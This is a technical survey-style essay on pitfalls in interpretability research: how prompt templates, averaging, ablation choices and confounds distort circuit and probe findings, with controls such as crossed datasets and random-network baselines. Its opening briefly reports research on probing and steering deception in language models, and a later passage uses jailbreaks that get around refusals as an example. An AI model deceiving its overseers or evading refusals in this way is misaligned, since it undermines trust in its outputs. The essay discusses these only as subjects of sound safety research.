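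Some evidence suggests that this happens with deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) probed for deception and tried to steer it by changing activations, and found that success at detecting deception does not guarantee success at controlling it. A direction that reveals deception may therefore be a poor place to intervene, even if the probe that found it is accurate and its label is correct.

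## How far does a circuit depend on the prompts used to find it?

A narrow dataset can mislead an analyst about a whole circuit as well as about a single neuron or probe. The analyst chooses the prompt templates, decides how to corrupt each prompt, and averages the scores over the prompts. Each of these choices limits which circuits the analysis can find, regardless of what the model computes.

### What the analyst fixes in advance

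Wang and colleagues filled their IOI templates with 100 English first names, and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each of these names and words was a single token, which kept the sentences aligned and let them average activations position by position. However, this excluded any name that the tokenizer splits into several tokens.

Their templates also come in two orders. If A is the receiver and B the giver, "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" has the order BABA. Putting Jessica first makes it ABBA. A person would solve both the same way, and analysts usually mix them in one dataset.

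The corrupted prompt determines which differences patching can detect. Suppose a head signals only that some name has occurred twice, and the prompt mentions "Michael" twice and "Jessica" once. If "Jessica" replaces the second "Michael", a name still occurs twice, so patching the head has no effect. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) used a third name instead. No name then occurs twice, so the same head can get a high score. Both results are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes to the prompt.

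*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) found that a model's answers can have similar meanings but different attributions, so even the choice of answer can affect which circuit is found.

Most methods then average each connection's score over the prompts and keep the connections with the highest averages. This can make a tiny difference between datasets look large. If the cutoff is 0.100, a connection that averages 0.101 on one dataset and 0.099 on another will be in the first circuit but not the second.

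### When the average describes few of the prompts

Suppose an intervention lowers the metric by 0.2 on three quarters of the prompts and raises it by 1.6 on the rest. The mean effect is

$$0.75 \times (-0.2) + 0.25 \times 1.6 = +0.25$$

An analyst who looks only at the mean will conclude that the intervention helps, although it does harm in most cases. More data won't fix this. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.025, so the mean is ten standard errors above zero and would hardly change with new prompts from the same mixture.

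An analyst who happened to write fewer templates of the kind that benefits could get the opposite result. If a share $q$ of the prompts benefits, the mean is $-0.2 + 1.8q$, which is negative when $q$ is below 1/9. Averaging absolute values gives 0.55, which measures the size of the effect but not its direction.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two real cases. In the first, an SAE feature seemed important for IOI when its effect was measured over all the prompts, but its activations showed that it was involved only in the BABA prompts. The second involved steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to make some answer more likely. On a set of statements about gun rights, the average effect grew smoothly with steering strength, but a significant fraction of the examples moved the wrong way. The note recommends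 reporting the variance along with the mean, and warns that trying one explanation of the variance after another looks like p-hacking.

Averaging can also merge two mechanisms into one circuit. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this by mixing sums such as "10 + 50 =" with entity-binding prompts, which state what is in each box and have the model name the contents of one. The researchers used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 5% of the model's connections, and tested them on new prompts.

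| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for sums, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. An analyst who assumed that all the prompts belonged to one task would see good faithfulness and have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. Since all three circuits are the same size, the single-task circuits must contain many connections they don't need.

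### Which value replaces the activation?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation:

- the type of unit
- whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along certain connections
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- the direction of the patch
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

Each of the earlier studies it compares differs from all the others in at least one of these.

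The choice of replacement value alone can change the measured effect several-fold. Suppose a head contributes 6 to the metric on the clean prompt, 4 on the corrupted prompt and 5 on average. Replacing its clean activation with the corrupted one lowers the metric by 2, with the average by 1, and with zero by 6. Most of the effect of inserting zero comes from removing something the head writes on every prompt, and that part of its output may have little to do with the task.

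Some early studies corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of important words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing a word. Their noise had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Replacing a word gives another ordinary prompt, whose right answer can serve as the wrong answer for the original prompt in the logit difference. Adding noise doesn't provide a wrong answer, so they used the one from the word-replacement pair for both methods.

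Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the amount of noise in GPT-2 small from 0.01 to 5, and the selected components changed with it. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2. They also compared settings on the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Summing scores and replacing activations with averages gave an EAP-IG circuit with 28 connections, while taking the median score and using corrupted values gave one with 10. The reported overlap implies that the two circuits shared only three connections, yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts.

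*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacement values greatly affected the size of circuits found by ACDC, an automated search that removes connections when doing so barely changes the output. On the IOI task in GPT-2, with the same threshold, the circuits averaged 353 connections when ACDC replaced the original activations with corrupted ones and 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros.

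Their smallest IOI circuit has three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. With every other connection set to zero, the circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one on 86.7% of prompts.

One possible explanation is that head 10.7 should attend equally to every position, because its queries and keys receive no information about the prompt. It is a Negative Name Mover Head, so it lowers the logits of the names it copies. It would therefore lower the logit of the repeated name more than that of the correct name, which occurs only once, leaving the correct name with the higher logit.

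If so, this circuit solves IOI by counting names, which works because every template repeats the giver's name. The full model does depend on these connections in some way, since removing any two of them lowers its accuracy to about 31%, although removing any one leaves it above 99%. Still, a head that attends equally to every position isn't doing what it does in the full model, so the circuit's success doesn't show that the model counts names.

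### How much do EAP-IG circuits vary?

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much of the variation comes from the model and the prompts. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact patching effect of each connection on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean for these exact effects, and often exceeded the mean for EAP scores, which estimate the effects from gradients. The gradient estimate therefore adds to the variation already present in the exact effects.

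They then tested whole EAP-IG circuits by bootstrapping. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and found a circuit for each one. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.561 with bootstrapping and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. Paraphrasing therefore gave more stable circuits on average, although Wu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that it can produce dramatically different ones.

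The results for IOI suggest that the two averages aren't easy to compare:

| Model | Overlap, bootstrap | Error, bootstrap | Overlap, paraphrases | Error, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% | 0.89 | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% | 0.88 | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% | 0.74 | 18% |

The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree. The Llama circuits from the bootstrap test mostly failed to reproduce the model's behaviour, so their instability is weak evidence of how the model does the task. They may also have been very small. In a separate comparison of settings with a similar error, the IOI circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had only 3 to 12 connections, and changing two or three of those greatly changes the overlap. By contrast, bootstrapping gave the same circuit every time for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2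 small.

The circuits also have more in common than pairwise overlap suggests. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small when they varied the data and settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of them, and seven appeared in more than 80%. The method evidently narrows the search a great deal, though it doesn't find the same circuit every time. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under bootstrapping as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

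Wu and colleagues reduced part of this variation by changing how EAP-IG weights its gradients. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a component's activation. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change during that step:

$$I(a) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial m(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

Here $x^0$ is the corrupted input, $x^K$ is the clean one, and $a^k$ is the activation at step $k$. Suppose $t$ runs from 0 to 1 along the path, and two components have activations $t$ and $t^2$. The first adds its activation to the metric, and the second adds 1.2 times the square of its activation, so their true effects are 1 and 1.2. With many steps, EAP-IG scores them 1 and 0.8, which reverses their order, while CEAP scores them 1 and 1.2.

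In GPT-2 and Pythia models, circuits found with CEAP on different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped about as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more. Some of the instability therefore came from the scoring method and was avoidable.

### Two groups of templates in GPT-2 small

CEAP didn't remove the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for one task, written in different templates. They used the circuit size at which the average deviation from perfect faithfulness fell below 0.2. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

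They infer that the model uses different circuits for different templates, but the scores could also change while the mechanism stays the same. Random error can't easily explain the two groups, because it would also reduce the overlap within each group. It also doesn't matter which prompt in a pair counts as clean, because swapping them reverses both the path and the sign of the metric, so CEAP's scores stay the same.

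The sentences may explain part of the split. In a template such as "The teachers that the girl", the next verb has to agree with the last noun, and only that noun changes in the corrupted prompt. In "The girl next to the teachers", the verb has to agree with the first noun, so attention has to carry information forward from it. Connections that carry this information can get a high score only in the second case. The model therefore has to do something different in each case, even though linguists call both agreement. But both circuits have to end at the same output, so this difference doesn't fully explain why they share almost nothing.

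Low overlap between circuits is, by itself, weak evidence that they use different mechanisms. Chen and colleagues changed only the names in indirect object identification (IOI) prompts and found that the circuits identified by edge attribution patching (EAP) overlapped less and less as the circuits included more connections. GPT-2 probably uses the same mechanism regardless of the names.

They also trained a search for a second IOI circuit, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Each circuit preferred the right name on every prompt.

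Chen and colleagues conclude that both circuits are active when the model runs normally, but their control experiment casts some doubt on this. When they removed the second circuit, along with 96 of the first circuit's connections, and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to 45.8%. Either those 96 connections are essential, in which case the circuits are less independent than they look, or the first circuit works only when other parts of the model are switched off.

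### Testing a circuit on another template

A more direct test is to find a circuit with one template and run it on another. Rai and colleagues did this with 32 variants of four tasks, including IOI prompts with two or three people and sentences in the active or passive voice. They found each circuit with 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

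The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit transferred to the other. In 86, only one did, and in the remaining seven, neither did. Those seven are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. A one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that the two partly overlap. All nine pairs for completing repeated sequences transferred in both directions, so not every change of wording had an effect.

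Overlap was a poor guide to transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer. An analyst who compared only lists of connections could easily have missed the difference between the first two groups.

Some circuits fail badly on prompts that differ from those used to find them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found with questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Wu and colleagues report a worse failure. They patched a circuit found on one prompt in a way meant to encourage a plural verb, but on another prompt the patch encouraged a singular verb.

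They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because a task can be written in countless templates. The transfer results support the narrower conclusion that one circuit can cover several known templates, as the mixture of sums and boxes also showed, but may still fail on new ones.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models trained to have mostly zero weights would reuse one circuit across templates. Overlap between templates increased as the models became sparser, but overlap between unrelated tasks increased by a similar amount. The models may instead have been using more polysemantic neurons.

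### Grouping prompts before looking for a circuit

Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which sorts the prompts into groups first and then finds a circuit for each group. In the version they tested, they scored every connection on each prompt and kept the smallest set of connections that accounted for 99% of the total attribution. They compressed each prompt's list of connections to 20 numbers and grouped similar prompts with k-means, a standard clustering method. They then used an existing method to find a circuit for each group.

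When a dataset mixed different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the method split a mixture of IOI prompts and repeated sequences into seven groups. Circuits from each task's groups worked on that task but hardly at all on the other. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks, so dividing the data alone didn't cause this pattern.

Within a single task, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits didn't transfer, the method placed all the IOI prompts, and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts, in groups dominated by one variant. The resulting circuits showed a clear division between the variants in four of the seven pairs and a weaker one in one other. Circuits from random groups showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method didn't consistently do better than random grouping.

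The researchers also gave the method the number of variants in each single-task dataset, because choosing the number automatically produced too many groups. Someone looking for unknown mechanisms wouldn't have that number. The groups depend on the same attribution scores as the circuits, so an error in the scores could create a false group. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, which seems right.

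### Consistent across prompts, specific to the task

A circuit that recurs on every prompt for a task may not be specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested consistency and specificity separately in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and hard versions of a science quiz.

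For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked either the attention heads and MLP blocks or the individual neurons, and kept the top 10%. The task's consensus circuit contained every unit that appeared in at least half of these lists. They then set the consensus circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 held-out prompts. As a control, they removed a random set of the same size and mix of heads and MLPs.

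| | Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the consensus circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent, and removing them usually hurt performance more than removing the control set, except on Boolean logic. But they weren't specific, since removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much. Neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent, except that removing the IOI neuron circuit didn't change IOI accuracy. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons.

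The size of the units explains some of this. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLPs, of which only 26 are MLPs, and the top 10% is about 23 units. In the Gemma models, more than 93% of the units in the EAP-IG task circuits were MLPs. Circuits for different tasks therefore could not differ much, and removing any one circuit disabled much of the model.

The low consistency of neuron circuits may also depend on the 10% cutoff. Llama-3.2-3B has 229,376 neurons, so each prompt's circuit contains almost 23,000. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in a larger Llama model. If these tasks need similarly few, most neurons in each circuit have little effect, and their ranking could easily change from one prompt to the next. Still, removing the small shared set of neurons damaged its own task much more than other tasks.

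Li and Subramani also found that units in only one of two tasks' circuits were generally not specific to that task. The exception was addition, where removing the heads and MLPs found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

### When is variation a finding about the model?

Variation between circuits is an error if it comes from something that can't affect the mechanism. Chen and colleagues kept the model, prompts and threshold the same and changed only the order in which ACDC examined the heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 connections, but only 174 appeared in every run. The search order doesn't affect how GPT-2 works, so these differences measure the uncertainty of the method.

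A faithfulness score can also vary simply because it is a ratio, which becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. For one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a deviation from perfect faithfulness of 0.267 with 31 connections and about 80 with a larger circuit. They trace such large deviations to prompts on which the model hardly distinguishes the clean input from the corrupted one. If the model's metric changes by 0.001 and the circuit's by 0.081, the deviation is 80, although the two changes differ by only 0.08. Reporting this difference alongside the ratio keeps a small discrepancy from being mistaken for a large failure.

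A difference between templates is more likely to be real when different methods find it. In GPT-2, several methods find a difference between ABBA and BABA prompts. The SAE feature mentioned earlier was involved only in BABA. Chen and colleagues removed the three connections of the smallest circuit from the IOI circuits they had already found, and average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they searched again without those connections, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80% on mixed prompts, but they did find circuits that worked well when they separated the two orders. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) used another tracing method and found that GPT-2's circuits depended strongly on the order of the roles. Pythia's depended more on surface wording, so analysts can't assume that a grouping of prompts found in one model applies to another.

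Agreement between methods can be hard to achieve. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. This complicates a proposal by Wu and colleagues to define a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, because two analysts using different scoring methods could disagree about which prompts belong to the task.

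## Which controls separate a mechanism from an accident of the dataset?

Suppose an analyst has 100 film reviews, half of them positive. In 90 of them, the positive reviews are long and the negative ones short. A unit that responds only to length will match the sentiment labels 90% of the time, so it could easily be mistaken for a sentiment unit. A crossed design includes all four combinations of sentiment and length equally often, so the same unit would match the labels only 50% of the time, which is chance level.

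| | Original set | Crossed set |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and long | 45 | 25 |
| Positive and short | 5 | 25 |
| Negative and long | 5 | 25 |
| Negative and short | 45 | 25 |
| Accuracy of a unit that tracks length | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a unit that tracks sentiment | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a unit active only on long positive reviews | 95% | 75% |

A unit can still respond to both sentiment and length when its accuracy is perfect. Let $s$ be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let $l$ be 1 for a long review and −1 for a short one. A unit with activation $3s + 2l$ has the right sign on every review, so it scores 100% on both sets. But its average activations in the four combinations, in the order of the table, are 5, 1, −1 and −5. Changing the sentiment moves the activation by 6 on average, and changing the length moves it by 4. An analyst should therefore compare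 the four averages as well as the overall accuracy.

The simplest way to get a crossed set from existing data is to discard reviews, but the rarest combination limits its size. Here it would leave only 20 reviews, five of each kind. The analyst can avoid this by writing new ones, taking a long positive review, writing a short version, and reversing the opinion in both. All four versions should go in either the training set or the test set, since otherwise a probe could rely on details of a film that appears in both. If every negative review is a reversed positive one, the negative reviews may all sound slightly unnatural, which gives a probe something new to detect. Starting from a negative review half the time removes that pattern.

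Crossing can only control for properties that someone has thought of. If every positive review contains the word "great", a unit that detects this word scores 100% on both sets. The analyst could cross that property too, but each yes-or-no property doubles the number of combinations. A concept with nine such properties needs 1,024 combinations, and some may be impossible to collect. Levinstein and Herrmann made this objection to truth probes, because nobody can confidently label true statements that people don't know to be true.

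Methods that look for concepts without labels also depend on variation in the data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. If the pairs vary enough, these networks provably recover the concepts, up to their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, what the networks recover won't correspond to either one. Joshi and colleagues also argue that a feature's label depends on the contrast set as well as the feature. If the honest texts in a set are also the formal ones, "honesty" and "formality" fit the feature equally well.

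### Training a probe on random labels

A probe can also score well because it's powerful enough to learn almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a measure of this called selectivity. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes that predict a word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

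| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the largest can memorise nearly everything. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably make them more selective. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer simply makes it easier to tell which word is present.

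That explanation is a problem for the method, because it means control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a technique that reads out a property by prompting the model. The technique reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, but another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that random labels measure only the probe.

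A confound in the dataset can give a probe high selectivity even when the probe doesn't use the target property. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes that property, which is too strong a claim for such a dataset. In the original set of reviews, a probe that uses only length scores 90%. Trained on a random label for each review, it would get about 50% on new reviews, because random labels are unrelated to both length and sentiment. Its selectivity is the difference, 40 points.

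A control can instead preserve the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept the success rate at each position unchanged. A probe that detects only position would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis did better on the real labels. The average gain in AUC was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position can't be the whole explanation.

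### Random networks and random circuits

In 2009, to demonstrate a problem with a standard analysis, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's activations correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% level. If an analyst tests 1,000 components unrelated to sentiment, about 50 will pass by chance.

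A standard correction for multiple tests removes that error. It doesn't help when a random network produces a large effect, and a random network can do so because it still gives different words different activations. The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks as well as on the trained one, and to calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

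where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score from the trained network and $T_b$ is the score from random network $b$. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just enough for the 5% level.

Linear probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. Much of the information is already present in the individual words and survives a pass through random layers, so a layer can contain it and still fail. The test measures what training has added.

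In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Probes on those embeddings explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, but in the last layers, probes did significantly better on the trained network than on the random ones. Compared only with guessing, the trained layers would have seemed to add knowledge of geography that came mostly from the embeddings.

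The same formula works for circuits if $T$ is faithfulness and the alternatives are random sets of components of the same size. Shi and colleagues developed hypothesis tests for circuits in 2024, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites these tests as the closest existing version of what it recommends. Random circuits are easy to beat, though. A random set of heads as large as the IOI circuit has only a 0.5% chance of containing all three Name Mover Heads, so a search that found those three and little else could still beat nearly every random set. Comparison with a circuit found for another task is a harder test, which Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLPs mostly failed.

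| Comparison | What it can rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | The probe only memorised a label for each word | The probe reads a property that accompanies the concept |
| Fully random network | The inputs and architecture are enough to produce the score | Training taught the model the accompanying property |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The embeddings are enough to produce the score | The later layers add the accompanying property |
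| Random circuit of the same size | Any set of that size would do as well | A different circuit, or one for another task, would do as well |

None of these comparisons replaces the crossed set. A trained model may represent the length of a review much better than a random one does, and a length probe would then easily pass the test against random networks.

### What an intervention adds

Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Elazar and colleagues that how well a probe extracts a property is not correlated with how much the property matters to the model's task. Replacing an activation and measuring the output directly tests whether the model uses that activation. But a confound in the prompts also affects how the result of this test is interpreted.

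Suppose a model scores a review as $0.6\,l + 0.4\,s$ and classifies the review as positive when the score is above zero. One unit carries $l$ and another carries $s$. The clean prompt is a long positive review, so its score is 1. The table gives the change in score after patching each unit with its activation from each of three corrupted prompts.

| Corrupted prompt | Patching the length unit | Patching the sentiment unit |
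|---|---|---|
| Short and negative | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Long and negative | 0 | −0.8 |
| Short and positive | −1.2 | 0 |

If all the pairs are of the first kind, patching the length unit turns the answer from positive to negative, while patching the sentiment unit doesn't. This shows that the model uses the length unit, but not what the unit represents, because sentiment and length change together in every pair. An analyst could reasonably but wrongly conclude that this unit is where the model represents sentiment, and more prompts of the same kind would only increase confidence in that conclusion. The other two rows show which property the unit represents, because each changes only one property.

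Joshi and colleagues sort claims by Judea Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Their main example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, that association supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, this supports a claim about the intervention's effect under the tested conditions. It doesn't establish that this is the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that succeeded.

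Some researchers argue that activation patching usually can't support counterfactual claims, because these require a model of which other factors stay fixed. This seems too strict for claims about activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the network itself as the causal model, with activations as its variables and layers as its equations, so an analyst can rerun the same prompt with one activation replaced and see what the network would have computed. The argument is more convincing for claims about concepts, because nothing in the network specifies which activations should change if a text became more honest but stayed the same in every other way.

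Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supports, for example "the model encodes" for a probing result or "the circuit" for a patching result. Excluding cases that rest only on conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47%. Hedges such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's level. Claude Opus 4.5 originally classified the claims, and people checked its classifications for 12 of the papers. Seven language models then classified the claims independently and agreed only moderately. The study measures how readers could misunderstand the papers, not whether the findings are wrong.

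An intervention can also leave several circuits equally plausible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which an input $x$, either 0 or 1, is copied to two units, $a$ and $b$, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only $a$, only $b$ or both gives the right output for every input when the analyst sets everything outside it to 0. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between $a$ and $b$. Setting only $a$ to 1 while the input is 0 rules out the circuit with only $b$, which predicts 0 when the network outputs 1. Setting only $b$ to 1 with the same input rules out the circuit with only $a$, leaving the circuit with both units. The paper acknowledges that this was easy because the two routes were known in advance. In a large network, it is difficult to find interventions that separate the routes.

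### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues tested whether a person could remove a confound without any examples that break it. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labelled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Their test set contained equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

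They trained one linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M and another on those of Gemma-2-2B, then found the circuit of SAE features behind each classifier's answers. The Pythia circuit had 67 features and the Gemma circuit had 46. The researchers then read text that activated each feature, along with the words the feature promoted, and judged whether it was relevant to profession. They marked 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features as irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women, and set them to zero. They call this method SHIFT. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same confounded biographies with those features still switched off.

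In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
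| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with crossed labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with crossed labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
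| Classifier trained on crossed data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

SHIFT with retraining did about as well as a classifier trained on crossed data, though it used no examples of male nurses or female professors. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on which features were removed. Retraining didn't bring the bias back, presumably because little gender information was left for the classifier to use.

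The strongest competitor was the concept bottleneck, which lets a classifier see only how closely a biography matches each concept on a list. On Gemma it did much better than SHIFT did without retraining. For the comparison with neurons, Marks and colleagues chose those that contributed most to predicting gender, and they attribute the neurons' poor result to their also helping to identify the profession. The comparison is less informative because these neurons were again dimensions of hidden vectors, and true neurons might do better.

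Only three features of the Gemma circuit remained, yet the retrained classifier reached 95%, so it must have used a lot of information from outside the original circuit. That is plausible because the circuit explained a classifier that had learned mainly to detect gender, and such a circuit would not be expected to include everything relevant to profession.

Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the confound beforehand. Their experiment doesn't fully test this, because the researchers who judged the features had built gender into the dataset themselves. Gender is also easy to recognise in text, and a confound such as writing style might be much harder to spot. SHIFT also needs an SAE with separate features for the confound. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Chanin and colleagues showing that SAEs can merge features that occur together, and removing a merged feature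 would remove part of the concept too. The crossed test set shows that the classifier stopped relying on gender, but it can't reveal a confound that nobody labelled.

### Checking automated analysis against published circuits

Language models can now do some of this work, so researchers need ways to check their explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that receives the components of a known circuit and works out what each one does. It proposes hypotheses, runs patching experiments, inspects attention and writes new prompts. A second step groups components with similar roles. They tested the agent on six published circuit analyses by human researchers, including IOI in two models, and used GPT-5 to judge which published description each explanation matched.

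The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received one fixed batch of results and wrote its explanations in a single pass. The agent used an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, often to test whether a hypothesis held on new kinds of prompt. Comparing only the final descriptions does not measure this testing.

The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier work had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head more accurately would get a lower score because its answer differed from the published label.

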